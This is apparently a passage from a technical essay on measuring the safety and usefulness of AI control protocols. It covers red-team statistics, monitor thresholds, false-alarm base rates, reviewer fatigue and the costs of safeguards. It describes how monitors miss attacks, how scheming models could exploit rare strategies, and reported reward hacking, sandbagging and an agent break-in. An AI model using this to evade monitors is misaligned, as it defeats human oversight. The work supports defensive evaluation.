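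Both limits assume that no step becomes more likely to succeed than it was in the test, whatever has happened so far. A shared hidden cause breaks this assumption. Suppose a task has two steps, and a hidden condition makes every attempt at either step succeed in 1% of deployments and fail in the rest. Treating the steps as independent gives a 0.01% chance that both succeed on the first try, but the true chance is 1%.

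### What a clean record shows

Suppose a red team tries one strategy in n independent runs and never succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n.

This is the *rule of three*. A clean record of 300 runs puts the limit near 1%, and a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 runs. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this particular protocol is below the limit. A protocol that fails 1% of the time would get through 300 runs without a failure only about 5% of the time. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

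When a test has no failures, the usual standard error is zero however few runs there were, so it is useless as a measure of uncertainty. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more broadly against intervals based on the normal approximation when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred data points.

The rule requires many more clean attempts when the risk is measured over a whole deployment. Keeping the risk over 100 attempts below 1% requires a risk of about 0.01% per attempt, and showing that takes about 30,000 clean attempts. Testing entire deployments instead takes just as many, since it requires 300 clean deployments of 100 attempts each.

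The limit a test can establish also depends on how the testers divide the runs among strategies. If they spread 300 clean runs evenly over ten strategies, they can put the average success rate below 1%. But each strategy has had only 30 runs, so the limit for the worst one is about 9.5%. To get the limit for the worst of the ten below 1%, they need 300 clean runs against each, or 3,000 in all, and the result still covers only those ten strategies.

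Correlated tasks weaken the evidence further. If ten tasks are slight variations on one another, a protocol that passes the first will probably pass the other nine, so those nine add little. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation within it. With 300 runs in groups of ten and ρ = 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so the runs are worth about 158 independent ones and the limit rises from 1% to about 1.9%. This is only a rough guide for rare failures, as Kaur notes, but the direction is right. In the extreme case of perfect correlation, each group counts as a single observation, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. The 300 runs are then worth 30, and the limit is about 9.5%.

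A red team that learns as it goes creates the same problem. Kaur counts an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each building on the last, as one trial. If ten experts do this and all fail, the testers have ten trials without a success, not a thousand, and the 95% upper limit on the chance that another such expert would succeed is about 26%.

Published results often leave out what readers need to make these corrections. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which recorded four problem cases among 328 prompts. That result is consistent with a rate between 0.33% and 3.09% per prompt. But the testers sampled five answers to each prompt, and the report did not include the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer.

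A clean record is also weak evidence of safety if the red team would have failed even against an unsafe system. Kaur proposes measuring how often the same procedure succeeds against a system known to be unsafe. Suppose it succeeds 90% of the time against an unsafe system and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign is nine times as likely with an acceptable system as with an unsafe one. If the rates are 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns are only about 7.6 times as likely. For a control evaluation, this suggests trying the red team on a protocol with a known weakness before trusting its failure against the protocol under test.

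If failures arise at random, testers can bound the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure no one has seen yet. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid even if testers check it after every run and stop as soon as it is low enough. In simulations based on real coding sessions, sorted into 538 kinds of failure, it took 3,045 sessions on average to get the bound below 10%.

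This bound does not apply to the chance that a scheming model will use an untried strategy, because the model's attacks are not random draws from ordinary use. Li and colleagues add that sampling can never put an upper limit on the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely unlikely event could do unlimited harm.

### Searching the runs an agent could produce

An AI agent, a model that acts through software tools, usually generates text partly at random, so the same request can lead to different outcomes. A few test runs will mainly show the most likely ones. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) introduces BOA, a program that also searches the other possible runs.

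BOA arranges the possible runs as a tree. It extends the agent's output by four tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, with up to ten alternatives at each point. When the agent calls a tool, the search runs the call and continues from the response. It explores widely at first, then goes deeper along branches that look likely to become unsafe. It drops any run whose probability is too small a fraction of that of a typical run of the same length, and a judge model labels the rest. The score is

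(total probability of the remaining runs judged safe) / (total probability of all remaining runs).

For example, suppose the search keeps three runs with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, and only the last is unsafe. The score is then 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94.

Lin and colleagues tested four open models on 72 prompts from an existing safety benchmark. BOA found unsafe runs on prompts that had been safe in a single test run, in which the model chose the most likely token at every step. The best average scores were 0.53 for Qwen2.5 (32B) and 0.52 for Llama-3.1 (70B). Lin and colleagues deliberately included prompts on which the models had failed or disagreed, so these scores don't estimate everyday safety. A more telling result is that Llama-3.1 (70B) averaged only 0.88 even on the prompts that all four models had handled safely in the single run.

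The search took between two and six minutes per prompt on average, with a cap of ten. When time ran out on a branch, BOA estimated the rest from a few random continuations, so a high score can come from an incomplete search. The score also assumes that the judge and the simulated environment are reliable, and it counts tool calls that don't work as safe, which can make a model that often gets them wrong look safer than it is. It is also unclear whether the experimental score weights runs by their probability. The definition does, but Lin and colleagues describe the experimental score as the fraction of explored runs judged safe. If that was a plain count, the scores would be too low, because the search favours unsafe branches.

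For control, the more basic limit is that BOA's score averages over the agent's own random choices. An unsafe run with a probability of one in a thousand lowers the score by about 0.001, or not at all if that probability is below the cutoff, but a scheming model could choose that run deliberately when it mattered. BOA's score therefore cannot be used as S, although BOA is good for finding out how often an agent will go wrong by chance, and the unsafe runs it finds could give a red team ideas.

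### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

A developer might object that a worst-case score is unfair to a model that may well be harmless. If the model is honest, it will never use the red team's best strategy, and precautions against that strategy waste some of its work.

S is conditional on scheming, so a low S does not imply that the model is scheming. The developer accounts for the model's probable honesty when weighting the score by the probability of scheming, so testers who also raise S for that reason count it twice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of scheming is 10% and S is 0.70. The estimated chance of a catastrophe from scheming is then 3%, but raising S to 0.90 would wrongly lower it to 1%.

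Kaur similarly bases the amount of evidence required on the prior odds that a system has an elevated rate of harm, and on how much worse it would be to deploy an unsafe system than to delay a safe one. If the odds are even and a wrong deployment is 100 times as bad as a wrong delay, the evidence must cut the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 runs without a failure to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 9,204 to distinguish 0.1% from 0.05%. If the odds were already 1 to 100, the same rule would allow deployment with no further evidence.

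The objection is stronger when the red team is more capable than the model. Skilled people with weeks to prepare may find strategies that the model could not find or carry out. Those strategies lie outside A, so the measured score can fall below the true one, and weighting by the probability of scheming does not correct for that. Testers can limit the problem by giving the red team only the time, tools and information the model would have. But they rarely know exactly what a model can do, and if they underestimate it, the protocol would look safer than it is.

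## The usefulness score and the costs it misses

Testers usually measure the usefulness score U as the share of honest tasks that the model completes correctly. This share is easy to count, but U is defined as the value of the work, which a safeguard can lower without causing any wrong answers. The table lists the ways a safeguard can reduce the value of honest work and whether each loss shows up in a task-success score.

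| Cost | How it arises | Recorded by task success? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | A check discards or spoils good work | Yes |
| Access to the stronger model | A weaker model does some of the work | Only if the weaker model fails the task |
| Time | Work waits for a check or a second attempt | Only if the task has a deadline |
| Computing | Monitors and repeated attempts use processors | Only if the test limits the budget |
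| Staff attention | People review flagged work and maintain the system | No |

The usefulness score covers even the second row only partly. A weaker model's clumsy program that passes the test gets the same credit as a stronger model's clean one, although the developer will later spend more time maintaining the clumsy one.

### Equal success at different prices

Suppose a developer gives a model 1,000 tasks a month, and each correct result is worth $40. The figures in this example are invented. Without a protocol, the model gets 900 tasks right and uses $2 of computing per task. The developer is considering two protocols, either of which would lower the number of correct results to 820. The "immediate" protocol checks each result right away with a large monitor, which doubles the computing bill and adds six minutes per task. The "batched" protocol runs a small monitor during quiet hours,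 which adds 5% to the bill but delays each result by three hours on average. Delaying one task by an hour costs the developer $2.

| | No protocol | Immediate | Batched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 900 | 820 | 820 |
| Value of results | $36,000 | $32,800 | $32,800 |
| Computing | $2,000 | $4,000 | $2,100 |
| Delay | $0 | $200 | $6,000 |
| Net value | $34,000 | $28,600 | $24,700 |

Both protocols keep 91% of the model's usefulness when it is measured by task success alone. When the score also accounts for the costs that task success misses, the immediate protocol keeps 84% and the batched one 73%. If the two are equally safe, they sit at the same point on the frontier under the first score, but the immediate protocol dominates the batched one under the second.

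The ranking depends on the price assigned to each hour of delay. Below about 66 cents an hour, the batched protocol is better, so a developer whose jobs run overnight with nobody waiting would choose it. A single priced score is therefore less informative than it looks, and testers can instead report success, added hours and added computing separately so that each developer can apply its own prices.

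### The slowdown of a whole project

Effective serial speed, one of the usefulness measures Shlegeris proposes, expresses all these costs in terms of how much more slowly the developer reaches its goals. This can give a very different result from adding them up task by task, because delays differ in how much other work they hold up, from none to all of it.

Suppose a safeguard makes the AI's work take 25% longer in a twelve-month project. If every step depends on the AI, the project takes fifteen months, as in Shlegeris's own example. If the AI's work makes up only 40% of the chain of steps that sets the finishing date, the project takes 13.2 months, and the developer moves at 91% of its former speed. If the AI's work runs alongside something slower and has enough slack, the project still takes twelve months. How the work is arranged also matters on a small scale. An agent that waits three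 minutes for approval after each of 40 steps delays the work by two hours, while 40 agents that each wait once, at the same time, delay it by three minutes.

Extra computing slows the developer only when it displaces other work. If a safeguard makes every task need 20% more computing and all the processors are busy, the developer can do only about 83% as many tasks. If idle processors can do the extra computing, the safeguard adds to the electricity bill but does not slow the project.

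Staff attention is the hardest cost to include in either measure. Strange Loop Canon's blog post *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* argues that safety work burdens a company more than the share of staff assigned to it suggests, because everyone else has to coordinate with those staff. Its example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees but, in the blogger's opinion, slows the business by far more than 2.5%. The post doesn't measure that slowdown, and it grants that the lawyers may prevent enough trouble to be worth it. In the Redwood Research essay, Shlegeris similarly suggests that for the few people inside AI companies who might add inexpensive safeguards, usefulness may depend largely on what is convenient given how the company is organised.

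In principle, speed is the more complete measure. But testers can measure task success in a short experiment, whereas nobody runs the same year-long project twice, with and without a safeguard. They therefore have to estimate the whole project's slowdown from a model of how its tasks depend on each other, and people who know the project well may disagree about that model.

### The running cost of a deployed safeguard

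Anthropic has published running costs for its constitutional classifiers, models that screen conversations with its Claude models for misuse, such as requests for help with chemical weapons. Anthropic generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The classifiers guard against dangerous users rather than a scheming model, so their costs are not the costs of control, but they show what a developer pays to run an automatic check on a large volume of mostly harmless work.

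The early figures are now out of date. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype had "impractically high refusal rates". An improved version added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, a difference of 19 in 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic (2025), in an announcement also called *Constitutional Classifiers*, describes this increase as not statistically significant. The 23.7% was estimated from the price of processing text and assumed an efficient implementation.

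The newer version has much less overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that applying the system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add about 1% to computing, and reports a 0.05% refusal rate on harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The two figures refer to different models, and the percentage of added computing depends on how much the guarded model itself uses. If the same classifiers used the same amount of computing per conversation on a model that needs one fifth as much, the 1% would become 5%.

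The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives the new safeguard's overhead as 3.5% of the previous safeguard's overhead, not 3.5% of the cost of running the model. If the previous safeguard added 23.7%, the new one adds 3.5% of that, or about 0.8%, which agrees with Anthropic's rounded figure.

Most of the saving comes from using the expensive check less often. Let c be the cost of a first, cheap check as a share of the cost of the full check, and let e be the share of traffic that goes on to the full check. The average cost, measured in full checks, is then

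c + e.

In an intermediate version of the system, the first check used about a third as much compute as the full one and passed on about 10% of traffic, so average compute was 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the full check's. The first check accounted for about 77% of that total. In the newest version, the first check reuses calculations that the guarded model has already made, so it adds almost no compute, and it passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The average falls to 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43, which matches the eightfold saving that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports.

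The fall in refusals is smaller than the reduction in computing and harder to interpret. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as a drop of 87%, but the 0.38% is a rise in refusals across conversations, and the 0.05% is the share of individual queries refused. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also lists refusal rates on live traffic for four versions: 0.073% for the previous generation, 0.038% and 0.036% for two intermediate systems, and 0.050% for the newest. By these figures, the newest version refuses about a third less often than the previous generation and slightly more often than the intermediate ones, although the versions guarded different models.

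Neither publication accounts for delay or the staff time needed to build and maintain the classifiers. A refusal rate also counts every refused query equally, whether the user wanted a joke or was partway through a week's research.

### Capability lost in training

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes run-time safeguards, which add delay and complexity, from training on safety data, which often weakens a model's general abilities. A developer can switch off a classifier and get the original model back, but safety training changes the model itself, so any ability lost that way is missing from every task, including tasks with no risk.

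People often call whatever they give up for safety, whether performance, money or time, the *alignment tax*. Sun and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a difference between two test scores:

Δ = Φ(θ_pre; D) − Φ(θ_safe; D).

Here θ_pre and θ_safe are the model's parameters before and after safety training, D is a set of general tests, and Φ is the model's score on them. A positive Δ is a loss. Since Δ depends on D, one model can have several alignment taxes. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, first on examples of safe answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 73.5 to 72.1, a tax of 1.4 points. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows exact instructions, fell from 64.3 to 51.9, a tax of 12.4 points. The tax can also be negative. The same training lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's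 IFEval score by 24 points but raised its score on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, by 4 points.

Sun and colleagues started with models that already had general training in following instructions. Their figures therefore measure the tax from an extra round of safety training, not the total since pretraining.

Developers can avoid some of this loss by using a slower training method. Sun and colleagues use a small set of ordinary examples to estimate which parameter changes would harm general abilities, then remove those changes from each step of safety training. When Qwen was trained on safe answers alone, its IFEval score fell to 57.3 under the standard method and to 63.0 under theirs. Their method took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for the standard one. The extra 67 minutes are needed only once, whereas a run-time check adds overhead to every task.

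A control evaluation normally leaves out the usefulness lost to safety training, because it measures usefulness against the untrusted model with no checks, which has already been through that training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model would complete 93% of tasks without safety training, completes 90% after it, and completes 82% once a protocol is added. The evaluation would report a loss of 8 percentage points, but the total loss from safety training and the protocol is 11. Leaving out the other 3 points is right when deciding whether to add the protocol, since the developer has lost them either way. It would be wrong to report the 8 points as the total loss from making the model safe.

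### Choosing the honest tasks

The measured loss of usefulness depends on the tasks in the test. Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, point out that evaluators usually measure safety on dangerous requests and usefulness on a separate set of ordinary ones. Ordinary requests rarely trigger a model's safety mechanisms, so they reveal little about how much usefulness is lost when those mechanisms act. Yoon and colleagues instead used harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

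They took 100 prompts from each of three collections of such requests and used each prompt in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, for 1,800 prompts in all. Four open models and an altered copy of each, with its refusal behaviour removed, answered every prompt. GPT-5-mini judged which answer in each pair was more helpful, seeing each pair twice with the order reversed. The "safety cost" is the altered copy's win rate. At 50% the two versions are equally helpful, and a higher figure means safety training has made the model less helpful.

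| Model | Safety cost in English | Average in the other five languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 28.4% | 39.4% | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 (32B) | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that safety consistently comes with a greater loss of usefulness for people who use other languages than for English speakers. The averages support this for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, but the difference is negligible for Llama-3.3 and reversed for Qwen3. Yoon and colleagues attribute the reversal to safety mechanisms that don't activate outside English. Their results on harmful requests give this only modest support, because safety training cut Qwen3's rate of unsafe answers by 72 points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other languages.

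The win rates for Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 are also well below 50%, so the judge usually preferred the original model to the altered copy, even outside English. This may be partly because removing the refusals made the models somewhat worse in general. On ordinary English benchmarks, the altered copies of both models scored about 2.5 points lower than the originals. The differences between languages are therefore more informative than the absolute win rates. Answer length also accounts for some of the gap, which shrank to 13.3 points for Gemma-3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 when Yoon and colleagues compared only answers of similar length.

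Yoon and colleagues repeated the comparison with 300 ordinary instructions unrelated to safety. The gap between English and the other languages fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma-3, and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. A test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed most of the difference for Gemma-3 and all of it for Qwen2.5.

Counting refusals would also have missed many differences in quality. In the hardest of the three collections, the safety cost rose and fell with the refusal rate. In the other two, the original and altered models usually refused at similar rates, yet the judge still found differences in quality. Where both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because it gave more usable steps and examples or covered more of the question, which a pass-or-fail score can miss.

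Yoon and colleagues studied refusals that models learn in training, but the same problem arises with separate checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that wrongful refusals rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic, as expected from a filter for chemical weapons. In a control evaluation, the equivalent is legitimate tasks that resemble sabotage, such as changing access permissions or deleting old records. If the evaluation includes no such tasks, it will understate how much the protocol reduces usefulness.

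A test made up only of borderline tasks would overstate how much a protocol reduces usefulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a developer's tasks are borderline, and that a protocol lowers success on them from 90% to 50% and on ordinary tasks from 90% to 89.5%. Overall success falls from 90% to 88.7%. Testing only ordinary tasks would miss more than 60% of that loss, while testing only borderline tasks would exaggerate it about thirtyfold. A random sample of 200 tasks would contain only about four borderline ones, too few for a reliable estimate. Testers would do better to run 200 tasks of each type, report the two results separately, and combine them using the actual shares of 98% and 2%.

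The same weighting applies to computing. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post, argues that developers could use extremely compute-intensive safeguards if they applied them only where a catastrophe is possible. If 0.1% of actions needed 100 times as much computing, the total would rise by only about 10%. The post acknowledges that this fails if the risk is spread widely across tasks. It also fails if the dangerous actions already use much more computing than average. If that 0.1% of actions started at 2% of the computing, the same increase would roughly triple the total.

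A small random test would measure such overhead poorly. With 200 equally large actions, there is an 82% chance that none triggers the high-overhead safeguard and the testers record no overhead. If exactly one does, they record an overhead of about 50%. They can get near the true 10% only by separately measuring the actions that trigger the safeguard and checking the developer's records for how often those actions occur.

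## Alarm thresholds, false alarms and review capacity

How much a safeguard reduces usefulness depends heavily on how often it interrupts harmless work. In trusted monitoring, the developer controls how often this happens by setting a threshold. The monitor gives each action a suspicion score, and a score at or above the threshold raises an alarm. A person usually reviews the flagged action, though the developer can also pass it to a weaker model or have the same model try again.

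### One threshold, two rates

The detection rate d is the share of harmful actions that raise an alarm, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of harmless actions that do. For a threshold t,

d = P(score ≥ t | the action is harmful)

f = P(score ≥ t | the action is harmless).

Both rates depend on the same threshold t, so the developer can't set them separately. Raising t reduces false alarms but lets through more harmful actions.

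*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses monitors that rate each answer from 0 to 10 for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended. The study converts these ratings into yes-or-no flags, using the threshold that gives 5% false alarms on a separate set of examples. It chooses a separate threshold for each monitor in each test environment because monitors use different parts of the scale, so a 4 from one may be as worrying as a 7 from another.

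Plotting d against f for every threshold gives the *ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve*. The curve starts at (0, 0), where the threshold is so high that no action raises an alarm, and ends at (1, 1), where every action does. A monitor that scored actions at random would follow the diagonal between these points. The better the monitor, the closer its curve comes to the top left corner, which represents full detection with no false alarms.

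An ROC curve can be converted directly into a safety–usefulness curve. In this invented example, the scores of harmless and harmful actions follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 and 3.61 respectively. Reviewers read every flagged action and always judge it correctly. A scheming model makes one harmful attempt, which causes a catastrophe unless it raises an alarm, so safety S equals the detection rate d. Each action is worth 50 cents and each review costs $10, so one false alarm uses up the value of 20 actions. Usefulness, as a share of what an honest model would achieve without checks, is therefore U = 1 − 20 × f, where f is the false alarm rate.

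| Threshold | False-alarm rate (f) | Safety (S = d) | Usefulness (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 0.99 | −1.00 |
| 2.33 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| 3.29 | 0.05% | 0.62 | 0.99 |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.46 | 0.998 |

Each threshold gives one point on the safety–usefulness curve, which is the ROC curve flipped left to right and stretched by a factor of 20. None of the five settings dominates another. But at a false-alarm rate of 10%, the reviews cost twice as much as the work is worth, so the developer would do better not to use the model.

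A measured ROC curve describes only the harmful actions in the test. Another attack strategy may have a lower curve, and the strategy that is hardest to detect at one threshold may not be the hardest at another. Because S is a minimum over strategies, testers need to find the lowest detection rate at the threshold the developer will use.

### Ten harmful actions in a million

Let b be the *base rate*, the share of all actions that are harmful. The share of work that raises an alarm is

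b × d + (1 − b) × f.

Suppose a model takes a million actions, ten of them harmful, and the monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1% (all invented figures). The monitor flags 0.00001 × 0.90 + 0.99999 × 0.01, or about 1.0009%, of the actions, which gives about 10,009 alarms, nine of them true. A reviewer would read, on average, more than 1,100 flagged actions for each harmful one.

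Now suppose the reviewers can read only 500 actions. If they picked a random 5% of the alarms, they would find about 0.45 harmful actions on average. Raising the threshold works much better because it keeps the actions with the highest scores. To cut the number of alarms to 500, the false-alarm rate has to fall to slightly below 0.05%, which leaves room for the true alarms. With the bell curves assumed above, detection then falls from 90% to 62%, so about four of the ten harmful actions get through unreviewed. If a single missed action is enough for a catastrophe, all ten must be stopped, and the chance of that falls from 35% to about 1% if the detections are independent.

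These results depend heavily on the assumed curve. A second invented monitor, whose detection rate is the false-alarm rate f raised to the power 0.0229, also detects 90% of harmful actions at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a test at that rate would not distinguish the two monitors. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, however, the second monitor detects 84% and the first detects 62%.

A developer who compared the two monitors by the area under the ROC curve, the usual summary, would choose the wrong one here. The area is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it is about 0.995 for the first monitor and 0.978 for the second. The first has the larger area because it does better at false-alarm rates above 1%, but a developer who can review only 500 actions will never use those rates. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for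 Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports both the area and the detection rate at its 5% threshold, which is more informative than the area alone. Still, in the million-action example a 5% false-alarm rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms, a hundred times as many as the reviewers could read.

Testers therefore have to measure the curve at very low false-alarm rates, which takes a lot of data. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below 0.05% requires about 6,000 harmless actions with no false alarms. Estimating a rate of 0.05% with a standard error one-tenth that size requires about 200,000 harmless actions. Ordinary work supplies many harmless actions, but the kind of work may change after the test. If the false-alarm rate drifts from 0.05% to 0.1%, the number of alarms doubles and half of them go unread.

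### Why rarity makes false alarms the limit

Computer security faced this problem before AI control did. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that the false-alarm rate limits how well a system can detect break-ins to a computer network. The *base-rate fallacy* is judging an alarm by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the condition is. The paper's introductory example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick.

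For alarms, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a flagged action is harmful:

P(harmful | alarm) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f).

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen computers that produces a million log entries a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten entries, make the base rate 20 in a million. If the detector catches all of these entries and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of them, about 58% of its alarms are still true. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection.

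The false-alarm rate f matters much more than the detection rate d because d can't exceed 100%. Even perfect detection produces true alarms on only a share b of all actions, while false alarms come from the harmless actions, which are far more numerous. For half of all alarms to be true, f has to be about b × d. In the million-action example, that is 0.0009%, or nine false alarms per million actions. Raising detection from 90% to 100% in that example would add only one true alarm, and the 10,000 false alarms would remain.

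Most alarms can be false even when attacks are fairly common. The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* gives an example in which 1% of network traffic is an attack and the detector correctly classifies 90% of attacks and 90% of normal traffic. About 92% of its alarms would be false.

Axelsson points out that when intrusions are this rare, an entry that raises no alarm is almost certainly harmless, whatever the detection rate. In the million-action example, 99.999% of unflagged actions would be harmless even if the monitor never raised an alarm. That percentage is the base rate of harmless actions, so it is not evidence of good monitoring.

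His argument needs some adjustment for a control evaluation, because the base rate there has no single value. An honest model makes no deliberate attacks, so every alarm in the usefulness runs is false and the share of work flagged is f. A scheming model chooses how often to attack, and might do so only once. The developer therefore doesn't need to know b to calculate S or U. But the base rate still determines what reviewers see, which can affect how carefully they read.

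### AI models as auditors of agent logs

Developers increasingly use AI models to read agents' logs because there are too many for people to read. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence. A million tokens is about 750,000 English words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute about 50 hours.

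OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a 2026 study of how well such auditing works. GPT-5 caught about 98% of reward hacking in agent logs but missed some subtle cases. AI auditors caught 71% to 81% of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it could, but all the sandbagging examples were synthetic. The auditors raised three false alarms for every two real catches. These figures are second-hand, since OpenTools is a news site and directory of AI tools.

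Only 40% of alarms were true at that ratio, which is far better than in the million-action example. But the ratio reflects how common misbehaviour was in the logs as well as how good the auditor was. With 98% detection, three false alarms for every two catches implies a false-alarm rate of

f = 1.5 × 0.98 × b / (1 − b).

If one log in 100 contained reward hacking, the false positive rate f would be about 1.5%. If one in ten did, f would be about 16%, and the auditor would be much worse. If only one log in 100,000 were harmful, an auditor with the lower rate would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each harmful log it caught, instead of 1.5. A developer therefore can't use the published ratio to predict how many alarms to expect in a deployment where harm is much rarer.

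Base rates for the same kind of misbehaviour differ greatly between models. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the AI security company Gray Swan measured reward-hacking rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Suppose an auditor catches 98% of cases on both models and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, a figure made up for illustration. About 97% of its alarms would be true for the Google model and about 14% for the OpenAI one, because the OpenAI model misbehaves less often. Gray Swan's figures come from test scenarios, and the rates in ordinary use may be quite different.

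Investigators who already know that something has gone wrong have an easier job. Redwood Research, which also examined the Hugging Face incident, counted about 700 attackers among some 1,200 agents. Because more than half of the agents were attackers, most alarms from even a mediocre auditor would be true. Its performance there would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a routine day with no attack.

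The 98% figure is also an average over the cases in the study, so it can't serve as d in a worst-case safety score.

### What false alarms do to reviewers

So far we have assumed that reviewers judge every flagged action correctly. Real reviewers make mistakes, and they may make more as false alarms increase. If reviewers recognise a share r of the harmful actions they read, the chance of stopping a harmful action is d × r, where d is the chance that the action is flagged and read.

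Axelsson assumed that the one security officer at his imaginary site could cope if half of all alarms were false, but he thought most operators would have lost faith in the system by then. His evidence came from power stations, paper mills and ships because nobody had run similar experiments on intrusion detection. He also cited a 1948 security text, which observed that guards respond less seriously to alarms when they are used to false ones.

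The more recent evidence from computer security points the same way. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical signals. They also report that 71% of analysts have burnout. That suggests analysts are overloaded, but burnout has many causes, and the figure doesn't measure how much r falls for each extra false alarm, which a control evaluation would need to know.

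Reviewing an agent's work can also be hard even when reviewers aren't tired. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), researchers working alone had about 90 minutes per log to look for planted sabotage. They struggled to find it even with an AI-written audit report and an AI coding assistant. At that pace, one person would need 750 hours, or nearly 19 weeks of full-time work, to review 500 logs.

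A lower threshold can reduce safety if the extra alarms leave reviewers tired or hurried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a team has 5,000 minutes for review. At a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, it can spend ten minutes on each of 500 alarms, and it recognises 90% of the harmful actions it reads. Lowering the threshold raises the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, which leaves one minute for each of 5,000 alarms, and the team then recognises only 50%. On the bell curves used earlier, the monitor's detection rate rises from 62% to 85%, but the chance of stopping a harmful action falls from 0.62 × 0.90, or 56%, to 0.85 × 0.50, or 42%. The lower threshold also delays ten times as much honest work for the same staff time, so the higher threshold dominates it on both safety and usefulness.

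A red-team exercise can easily miss this effect. If half of the flagged actions are attacks, reviewers will soon expect that rate. At the 0.05% threshold in the million-action example, about one flagged action in 80 is harmful, and with an honest model none are. Testers should therefore mix the attacks into a realistic number of false alarms and run the exercise long enough for reviewers' attention to fade. In deployment, the developer can keep measuring r by adding known harmful examples to the queue. With 500 reviews available, 25 such examples would use 5% of them.

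Even an attentive reviewer can prevent harm only if they read the alarm in time. Srikumar and Nguyen mention an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive company and user data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. If flagged actions go ahead while they wait for review, d × r measures how often the developer discovers the harm, and the developer may prevent it much less often.

### Better monitors and more reviewers

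Hiring reviewers lets the developer lower the threshold and move along the same ROC curve, while a better monitor changes the curve itself. The table compares the monitor from the earlier example with a hypothetical better one, whose scores for harmful actions centre on 4.57 instead of 3.61. As before, reviewers correctly judge everything they read.

| Reviews per million actions | False-alarm rate | Detection, first monitor | Detection, better monitor |
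|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.05% | 62% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 70% | 93% |
| 5,000 | 0.5% | 85% | 98% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 90% | 99% |

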